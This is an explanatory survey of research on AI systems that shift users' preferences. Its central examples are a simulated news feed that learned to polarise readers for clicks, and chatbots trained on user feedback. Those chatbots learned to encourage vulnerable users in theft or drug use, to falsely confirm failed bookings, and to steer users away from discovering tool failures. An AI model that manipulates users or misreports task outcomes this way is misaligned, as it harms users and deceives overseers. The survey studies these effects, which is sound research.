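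User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender can affect θᵀ and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect anyone's interests. The causal test compares Nadia with how she would have been without an assistant, while this definition compares the assistant with how it would have behaved if it had been trained where recommendations couldn't change users' interests.

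The feed's scoring rule stays the same, since a click earns one point both before and after the user changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for systems that interfere with their own reward function therefore won't work here. One possible exception is to reward the feed according to a model of what the user liked at the start, but this risks locking in the user's original preferences, as happened with Omar's taste in reading.

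In the simulation, a feed recommended 30 posts one after another, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. There were five kinds of user. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for either of the others, and the "strong right" user was the mirror image. Two more users leaned moderately to one side, and the fifth preferred the centre.

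Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made social media users more polarised. The feed used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try.

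They then tested the trained feed 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the recommendations to identify their preferences. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the run, it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, what he already preferred. It used the same strategy on four users who weren't part of its training.

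A rough calculation shows why this produced more clicks. Suppose each opposing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth. If the feed has already identified her politics and shows her only left-wing posts, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, those get only 0.7 expected clicks, but they raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the 75% ceiling. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then get 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of about 18.

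The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that one exists on real platforms, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. They also found that a crude recommender earned similar rewards by choosing the first ten posts at random, then staying with whichever source had done best. They take this as a further reason for concern, since training kept arriving at the polarising strategy although a less manipulative one did about as well. But the crude recommender would also have polarised people a little. About three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side, enough in the calculation above to raise the strong-left user's chance from 40% to about 53%.

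### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models can learn similar tricks from thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama 3 model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, then trained it to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

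Some users wanted support for harmful plans and approved of replies that gave it. Others wanted to book something, but the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the first group in things like theft and drug use and falsely telling the second group that their bookings had gone through.

Not all real users would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran another version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% did. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and to treat everyone else appropriately. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed it too.

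The researchers then tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a talk about the project, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), Carroll says that this reduced the harm in some settings but produced subtler behaviour. When a user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the trained model suggested that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and that she might try a shorter film first, rather than lying about the booking as before. If she gave up on the tickets, she would never find out that the tool had failed.

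Most of these results fall short of what the incentive view describes. The therapy conversations consisted of a single reply, so the model could not gain from a lasting change in anyone. It learned to recognise people who would already welcome bad advice, which exploits their weakness but doesn't require changing them.

The closest match was a setting where users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. It therefore gained higher ratings by changing what its users did and how they felt. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, because the harmful choice always led to a good experience.

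### What happened with real users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained about its flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the update by the end of the month. In its fuller account, OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

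OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and, at the same time, changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

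Before the release, some testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI also tried it on a small share of its users, who liked it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, these results persuaded the company to go ahead. Users' reactions thus helped to select a model that OpenAI later judged harmful.

OpenAI's explanation concerned the model's behaviour, so the episode doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences. The company also didn't describe an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The case resembles the clickbait example more than Bob's, because the flattery pleased users at first but many soon tired of it.

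OpenAI's remedy fits this diagnosis. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to resent. But Theorem 1 suggests a risk, because a year is long enough for an assistant to change what satisfies its user. Long-term ratings expose an influence only if people eventually dislike its results, and Alice would have reported high satisfaction at the end of her year.

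If models learn sycophancy from people's choices between replies, those choices should favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets of human choices. They had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user, then compared the replies people chose with those they rejected.

| Collection | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
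|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was fairly weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. The collections differed sharply on invalid claims about morality and relationships. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but less often by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The pressure to flatter therefore seems to depend on which people a company asks for reactions and what it asks them to judge.

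Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found an effect that needs no further training. When they placed a matching profile of the user directly before her question, 14 models became more likely to agree inappropriately, by 7 percentage points on average. The profiles and questions in this test were synthetic. Notes about Alice could therefore make an assistant with memory more agreeable, even if it never earned a reward from her.

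These studies explain why a system might please people in bad ways. Supporting the incentive view also requires evidence that pleasing someone changes her and that the changed person gives better scores. So far, this effect appears in the simulations, where the researchers built it in, but not in this evidence from real users.

### Making the user easier to predict

Ammann argues that an assistant that only tries to predict what its user wants can also gain by changing her, though it may seem safer because it aims at accuracy rather than approval. A forecaster can usually improve only by understanding things better. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't affect the rain. But an assistant that predicts what its user wants for dinner also suggests it, and the suggestion affects what she eats.

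Suppose Alice is equally likely to choose a burger, soup, salad or pizza, so the assistant's best guess is right 25% of the time. If its suggestions gradually lead her to choose burgers on nine evenings out of ten, guessing "burger" will be right 90% of the time. The assistant's guesses improve because her choices vary less, even though it understands her no better than before. Ammann gives a similar example, in which an assistant narrows someone's tastes until they always ask for burger and fries and no longer explore new dishes.

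A system can gain by changing its users even when no one acts with malice. The change fails Ammann's test of self-direction, and it may also leave the person with simpler values than she had before. Businesses can profit from customers whose behaviour is easy to predict, so they have a reason to welcome this result.

The argument depends on how the assistant learns. A model trained once on old records couldn't have learned to steer Alice, because its guesses had no effect on those records. It could learn to steer her if its developers kept retraining it on choices its suggestions had influenced.

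One critic objected that systems don't always gain from predictable users. Clickbait may get a click now but make the reader harder to predict later. A system rewarded for approval may do best with someone fickle but easily pleased. If Alice came to rate any dinner 9, such an assistant would score higher than if she always wanted a burger and rated it 7, even though nobody could guess what she would order.

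Ammann agreed that the pressure comes from prediction combined with its commercial use. With that qualification, her argument identifies a real danger with assistants that developers reward for accurate guesses. For other assistants, the direction of the pressure depends on what developers reward.

### Does it matter whether the system gained?

Suppose two assistants each reduce Nadia's share of articles from 55% to 40%. The first learned to do this because people who prefer clips click more often. The second lists the shortest items first because a programmer thought the menu looked tidier that way. Nadia ends the year with the same preferences in both cases and knows equally little about what caused them. If the first assistant changed her, it is hard to deny that the second did too.

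Despite the name, a system can have an "influence incentive" under Carroll and colleagues' formal definition even if it gains nothing by changing its users. They imagine a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to shift people's preferences, every best policy shifts them, so the system has an influence incentive. They deliberately made the definition this broad, partly because side effects can be serious. User tampering is a narrower category that excludes the random system, which would behave the same way if its users couldn't change.

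A system can also gain from a change that its user has good reason to want. The reading tutor does better when its pupil comes to love books, which is what her parents hired it to achieve. So an incentive to change the user is neither necessary nor sufficient for the change to be troubling.

A defender of the incentive view can reply that incentives still matter because they give change a direction. A tidy menu might lead one user towards clips and another towards poems, depending on which items are short. A system that gains from certain preferences will push everyone it can towards them, whether or not they are good for anyone. But accidental influence can have a direction too, since Priya's assistant always left out the train, and recommenders that optimize only for the next click often make what people watch more alike without gaining from the similarity.

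The defender is more convincing in saying that incentives make the pressure persist. If someone tells the programmer about the menu, she can fix the problem by reordering it. When Williams and colleagues tried to filter out harmful conversations, the reward for avoiding bad news remained, and the model learned another way to earn it. Developers who remove one form of incentivised influence should therefore expect others to appear. But the effect on a user can last even when the pressure doesn't, since a single accident could give Nadia a taste she keeps for life.

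Some engineers therefore try to design systems that can't gain by influencing users, assuming that any remaining side effects will be fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, and the researchers who formalised it found an exception themselves in a simulated recommender.

Incentives also affect who is responsible. Developers choose what to reward, and they can often work out in advance what a system would gain by changing people. If they release it anyway, they can't treat the result as bad luck, even if nobody wanted it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out to define this kind of case. The programmer with the tidy menu had no such warning, so we would blame her less, at least until someone warned her.

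But responsibility is a separate matter from whether Nadia has changed, and an accidental effect can later become an incentivized one. Suppose the company compares several menus, sees that people click more when the shortest items come first, and keeps that version without asking why. Although the menu program still has no objective and learns nothing, the company has now selected it for an effect that may come partly from changing users, much as OpenAI released an update because people in a short trial liked it. To find such an incentive, we have to look at how the company chooses between versions as well as how it trains each one.

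## Measured changes in people who use feeds and chatbots

The news feed that learned to polarise its readers did so in a simulation, where the researchers had decided in advance how people would react. Experiments with real users measure how people actually react. Several now follow people for days or weeks, though none lasts as long as Alice's year with her assistant. They mostly measure political attitudes, stated preferences and social habits.

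### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without the company's help. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the feeds, assigned at random. Because 76% of these people had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% had not, the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

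The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacking a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
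| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

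The experiment doesn't establish that switching the algorithm off fails to reverse its effects, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already been using it, and they may differ from people who had chosen the chronological feed. Still, Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason the effects might last. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so the activists' posts would keep appearing after that person switched back.

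If that is the reason, part of the lasting change is in the list of accounts rather than in the person. We could check by clearing the list and seeing whether her earlier views returned.

The same explanation may apply to a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The study replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes, but it tested only the effect of switching the algorithmic feed off.

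Switching a whole algorithm on or off can also hide the effects of particular kinds of post. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X for ten days. One experiment cut exposure to posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party by 91.2%, and another raised it by 23.1%. In total, 1,256 people completed the two experiments. Reordering these posts changed affective polarisation, unlike switching the whole algorithm.

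Gauthier and colleagues report that earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see more and more of what they already agree with. But those findings are about what YouTube shows people, and its recommendations could change what viewers want without creating a bubble.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A chatbot can change someone's political opinions in a single conversation, but in most experiments researchers pay people to have it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot discusses politics only if the subject comes up.

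They built a chatbot with most of the features of ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants simply got used to it, doing paid tasks such as planning trips. Those who already used another assistant could bring their settings and preferences with them. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

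- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

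All participants could earn money each week by having at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the results.

| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued for | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
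| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The shift of 0.034 was only just statistically significant, and the one-point change in the hypothetical vote was not. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no shift and no sign of one building up.

The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it bears on everyday worries about jobs and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the first group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to 60%. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

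But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who heard the argument because of them, the average effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

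The arguments were also short. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark about a policy probably influences people much less than a sustained discussion.

Any effect may have faded quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had offered one within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting these figures causally, because people who talk about the economy just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

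A preliminary experiment found a more lasting effect. In the third of the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. People who got the favourable version were 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media afterwards and still 0.101 more positive three weeks later. A conversation about a subject can therefore affect people for weeks, at least when they are paid to have it.

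We don't know how long the much larger shift after the open conversation lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the effect of the hidden arguments was so small.

The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change people's views on one policy by giving its chatbot a discreet instruction. It is a limited test of what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. Views on a more divisive issue would probably have been harder to shift.

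We can learn much less about values and habits from the basic income experiment. An assistant can argue about basic income only when the subject fits the conversation, but it can agree with its user, or offer to write a message for her, in almost any conversation. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* briefly changed people's value priorities without naming a value. The comparison group in the basic income experiment also used a chatbot for all eight weeks, so if regular use made everyone less inclined to ask a friend, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

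### A month of daily conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a study with OpenAI that tested whether talking to an AI changes whom people would rather confide in. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. At the beginning and end, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a human. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

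Most of the change came from people whose conversations could become personal.

| Conversations | Chose an AI, day 1 | Chose an AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Compared with non-personal conversations, personal conversations raised the preference for AI by 12.8 percentage points (11.6 − (−1.2)) and lowered the preference for humans by 8.8. Open-ended conversations, which are closest to ordinary use, raised the preference for AI by 10.7 points and lowered the preference for humans by 3.9, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

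No group went without AI, so the study can't show how much of the overall rise came from using ChatGPT. People might have come to like AI more during that month anyway, perhaps because their friends were using it. The steady figures for non-personal conversations are evidence against this, unless those conversations made people less inclined to confide in AI, which could have hidden a general rise.

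Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the study, or 39%, were in the final analysis. The researchers left out people who missed too many daily tasks, surveys or conversations, so the results describe people who were willing to talk to a chatbot nearly every day for a month. These may be the people most likely to come to like it.

Dropout may also have made the groups less comparable. On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group chose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The analysis adjusts for people's starting preferences, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways.

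The researchers also found that people were more likely to choose an AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection for them. These responses may have caused the shift, but the preference could also have come first, because people who like confiding in a chatbot give it more feelings to validate.

### Familiarity and personalisation

*Tailored to you* tested whether an assistant that remembers its user is more likely to change them than one that starts afresh each time. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had summaries of their previous conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long survey they had filled in.

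Repeated use changed people more than personalisation did. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and personalisation did not speed this up. They also came to rate the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek care or friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things.

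Personalisation did have a few effects. At first, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for a new chatbot to act as if it knew them. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After the five days, people whose chatbot either had no information about them or drew on their past conversations had become less comfortable asking other humans for advice. People whose chatbot used the survey profile showed no such decline. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. But every group used AI, so the decline may also be partly due to thinking about one's relationships every day for a week.

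Five days is also too short to test what an assistant could do using months of notes about someone. The results show only that people can grow attached to a chatbot without such notes.

People may also bring their feelings about one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' perceptions of the new chatbot began to resemble their perceptions of their own companion. If an experiment uses a plain chatbot as a neutral comparison, regular users may therefore not experience it as neutral for long.

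### Taking the assistant away

Another way to find out whether an assistant has changed people is to see what they do without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, did this for the skill of spotting fake news. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, discussed their answers with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but their accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start.

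Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect false news, but their results give a reason to doubt this. Participants also judged some items alone before each discussion, and their accuracy on those items did not change significantly. If they had lost the skill, that accuracy should have fallen too. Their accuracy after the discussions may instead have fallen because they were tired or still expected the chatbot to do the work. There was no comparison group without the chatbot, and the 67 participants judged only a few new items each time, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

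In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid a randomly chosen group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of more than thirty assistants.

Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the difference in time spent socialising between the groups grew over time. Their general mood and working hours did not change detectably. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

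Some participants said they had turned to other people for things they would normally have asked an AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. This suggests a change of habit more than a change of values. Someone who gets recipes from an AI may speak to her family less but care about them as much as before. The effect was stronger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, as we would expect if the habit takes time to form.

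Uneven dropout may have affected the result. People could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI for two weeks, but less than $6 for giving it up for a single day. This may be why 85.9% of the two-week group finished the final survey but only 74.3% of the control group did. If the control group had finished at the same rate, about 37 more of its members would have answered. To explain the whole difference in loneliness, those 37 would have had to be about three quarters of a standard deviation less lonely than the members who did answer. That seems unlikely, but a smaller gap could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout.

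Experiments like this one measure the effect of stopping, and the results for X's feed suggest that this may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. If years of using AI had changed some people in ways that take longer than two weeks to wear off, a break that short would not reveal the changes.

### Signs of influence in real conversations

Experiments involve a few thousand volunteers, while an AI company has records of millions of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

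To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Another rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred.

| What might be distorted | An example of severe potential | Share of all conversations with signs that it occurred |
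|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | A user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.018% |

The most common kind of severe potential was for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If people had 100 million conversations with AI a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

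These rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. The scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a case as agreement even if the model rated it "severe" and the human rated it "moderate".

Users seemed to like many of these conversations. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average, however, where users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore help detect influence that people come to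 regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

Sharma and colleagues identified potential for distortion, which doesn't show that anyone changed. Suppose Omar describes a quarrel with his friend Karim and asks whether Karim was in the wrong, and the assistant says yes. If Omar regularly asked for such verdicts, the researchers would count this as potential for a distorted value judgment. But he might ignore the assistant, or he might already have reached the same conclusion. To know whether the assistant changed how he judges his friends, we would need to know how he judged them before and how he would judge them now without it. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they couldn't tell.

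Even the signs that disempowerment occurred don't establish an induced shift. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with something the user already suspected. A man who leaves the conversation convinced that his colleagues are spying on him may have come to believe it anyway. The researchers must also have missed some cases, because people who regret following an assistant's advice often don't come back to tell it.

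The study is most useful for showing which users to examine, because an experiment on software developers could easily miss effects that are common among people asking about their marriages.

### Detecting an induced shift

To detect an induced shift, a study needs a comparison group, repeated measurements, a follow-up after people stop using the system, and a record of what they do as well as what they say. None of these studies fully meets all four requirements.

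| Study | Comparison | Measurements | Follow-up after use stops | Behaviour recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | The other feed | Before and after, for some questions | No | Accounts followed |
| Velez and colleagues | The same chatbot without secret instructions | Weekly | No | Use of the chatbot |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Other topics of conversation | First and last day | No | Conversations, but not whom people confided in |
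| *Tailored to you* | A chatbot with no personal information | Daily | No | Personal details revealed |
| Rani and colleagues | None | Three times in a month | No | Answers to a test |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day without AI | Five surveys and daily questions | Two weeks without AI, then a survey after use resumed | Use of ChatGPT, for some people |
| Sharma and colleagues | None | Single conversations | No | Conversations |

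The comparison group should include people who go without a chatbot, since comparing two chatbots can't reveal an effect that both share. Estimating people's baselines from old records, as in the 2022 work on recommenders, can help plan such a study but can't replace that group.

Repeated measurements show when a shift begins and whether it grows. They also make small shifts easier to detect, because people's earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. In the basic income experiment, the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, was 0.018. It would have been nearly 0.04 if the researchers had compared only the groups' final answers. They reduced it largely by adjusting for what each person had said about basic income before the experiment, which improved precision about as much as recruiting four times as many people would have.

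Even a precise average can hide a large effect on a few people. If an assistant shifted one user in a thousand by one standard deviation and no one else, the average would move by only 0.001 standard deviations. To detect this, researchers need to recruit people at particular risk or compare how many people in each group changed substantially.

Following up with people after they stop using the system helps to distinguish a lasting change from one that the system has to keep renewing. Researchers should follow up more than once, since a change that is still there after a week may be gone in three months. They also need to check what people still have from the system, such as accounts they began to follow or a routine they learned. If Alice gives up her assistant but still has a burger delivered automatically every Friday, we can't infer much from her dinners about what she now wants.

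Recording behaviour matters because people's reports can be wrong. Two weeks after the break from AI, people who had given it up for longer reported using it much less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use. In *Tailored to you*, people whose chatbot remembered them did not report revealing more than others, but a count of the details in their messages suggested that they had. People who had encountered hidden arguments about basic income were less likely to say they would keep using the chatbot, but they had sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks.

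Automatic records can also provide data on people who stop answering surveys. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) recruited 17,095 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to install a browser extension that could change what they saw. Only 5,294 still had it the following January, but the extension collected data on many people who never completed the final survey.

Behaviour alone isn't enough either, because people can choose only from what a system offers them. The best measure is a real choice from the same options for everyone, made without the system's involvement. For Alice's case, researchers could recruit people who want to eat better and randomly give half of them an assistant and the other half a recipe book. Every month, both groups would say how much they care about their health and choose a week of free meals from the same menu. After a year, everyone would go without their assistant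 or recipe book for three months and keep choosing meals.

If the assistant's users chose more burgers but cared about their health as much as the others did, the assistant would probably have changed their habits or tastes rather than their values. If the difference disappeared during the three months, the difference would have depended on continued use. Finding a comparison group might be the hardest part because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people who don't use AI are becoming scarce. Researchers may increasingly have to pay users to give up their assistants, which may already have changed those users.

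## When many small changes add up

Small effects can add up because people may use an assistant for years. Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income hardly changed people's views, and a company could reasonably call that harmless. The developers of Alice's assistant could defend each of her conversations in the same way, since none had an effect she would have noticed, yet by December she had stopped worrying about her health. Testing one conversation at a time would not detect this change.

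### A heap of conversations

Imagine that we could measure how much weight Alice gives to her health on a scale from 0 to 100. Over a thousand conversations it falls from 80 to 30, by a twentieth of a point each time. The developers could argue as follows:

1. One conversation did not change Alice.
2. For any number n, if n conversations did not change her, then n + 1 conversations did not change her either.
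3. Therefore, a thousand conversations did not change her.

Both premises seem true, because a twentieth of a point is too little to turn an unchanged person into a changed one. But the conclusion seems plainly false. A critic could also reverse the argument. If a thousand conversations changed Alice, then surely 999 would have too, and repeating this step leads to the equally absurd conclusion that the first one changed her.

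This is a form of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so no number of grains should make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the puzzle requires a series of cases in which each hardly differs from the next, but a word such as "heap" applies at one end and not at the other. It also mentions the "dieter's paradox", in which someone doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make to her weight.

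Alice's conversations form such a series only if each has a small effect and part of that effect lasts. A single lie about her blood test could change her all at once, and then it would be false that one more conversation never makes the difference. If each effect vanished before the next conversation, she would be unchanged after a thousand, and there would be no paradox.

Most philosophers reject the premise that one more conversation never makes the difference. They disagree about what is wrong with it, and their explanations suggest different ways to set a threshold.

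Epistemicists think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On their view, one conversation, perhaps the 412th, turned an unchanged Alice into a changed one. Timothy Williamson adds that we can know which side of a boundary a case is on only if very similar cases are on the same side. Developers who accept this should stop well before they think Alice might have changed, because near the boundary they could judge correctly only by luck.

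Supervaluationists hold that our use of the word "changed" doesn't settle where its boundary lies. Perhaps we could acceptably draw the line at a loss of 10 points, 30 points or anywhere in between. A claim about Alice is true if it holds wherever we draw the line in that range. She is definitely unchanged before her 200th conversation and definitely changed after her 600th, and in between neither claim is true. This would give developers two thresholds with room for judgment between them. But the edges of the range are vague too, since nobody thinks that 10 points is an acceptable place for the line and 9.95 isn't.

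Degree theorists hold that a claim can be partly true. Suppose "Alice is unchanged" loses a thousandth of its truth with each conversation. On a standard version of the theory, the claim that one more conversation makes no difference is 99.9% true at every step, but the small shortfalls add up, and after a thousand conversations "Alice is unchanged" is completely false. The numbers are hard to justify, especially if Alice has come to care less about her health and more about her friends.

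Contextualists think the boundary moves with the context. When we consider two neighbouring cases together, we treat them alike, so the premise seems true of whichever pair we are considering. This explains how someone who compared each of Alice's weeks with the one before could review her whole year and find no change. The view also allows the boundary to depend on our purposes, so her doctor might count a loss of 10 points as a change when her friends would not.

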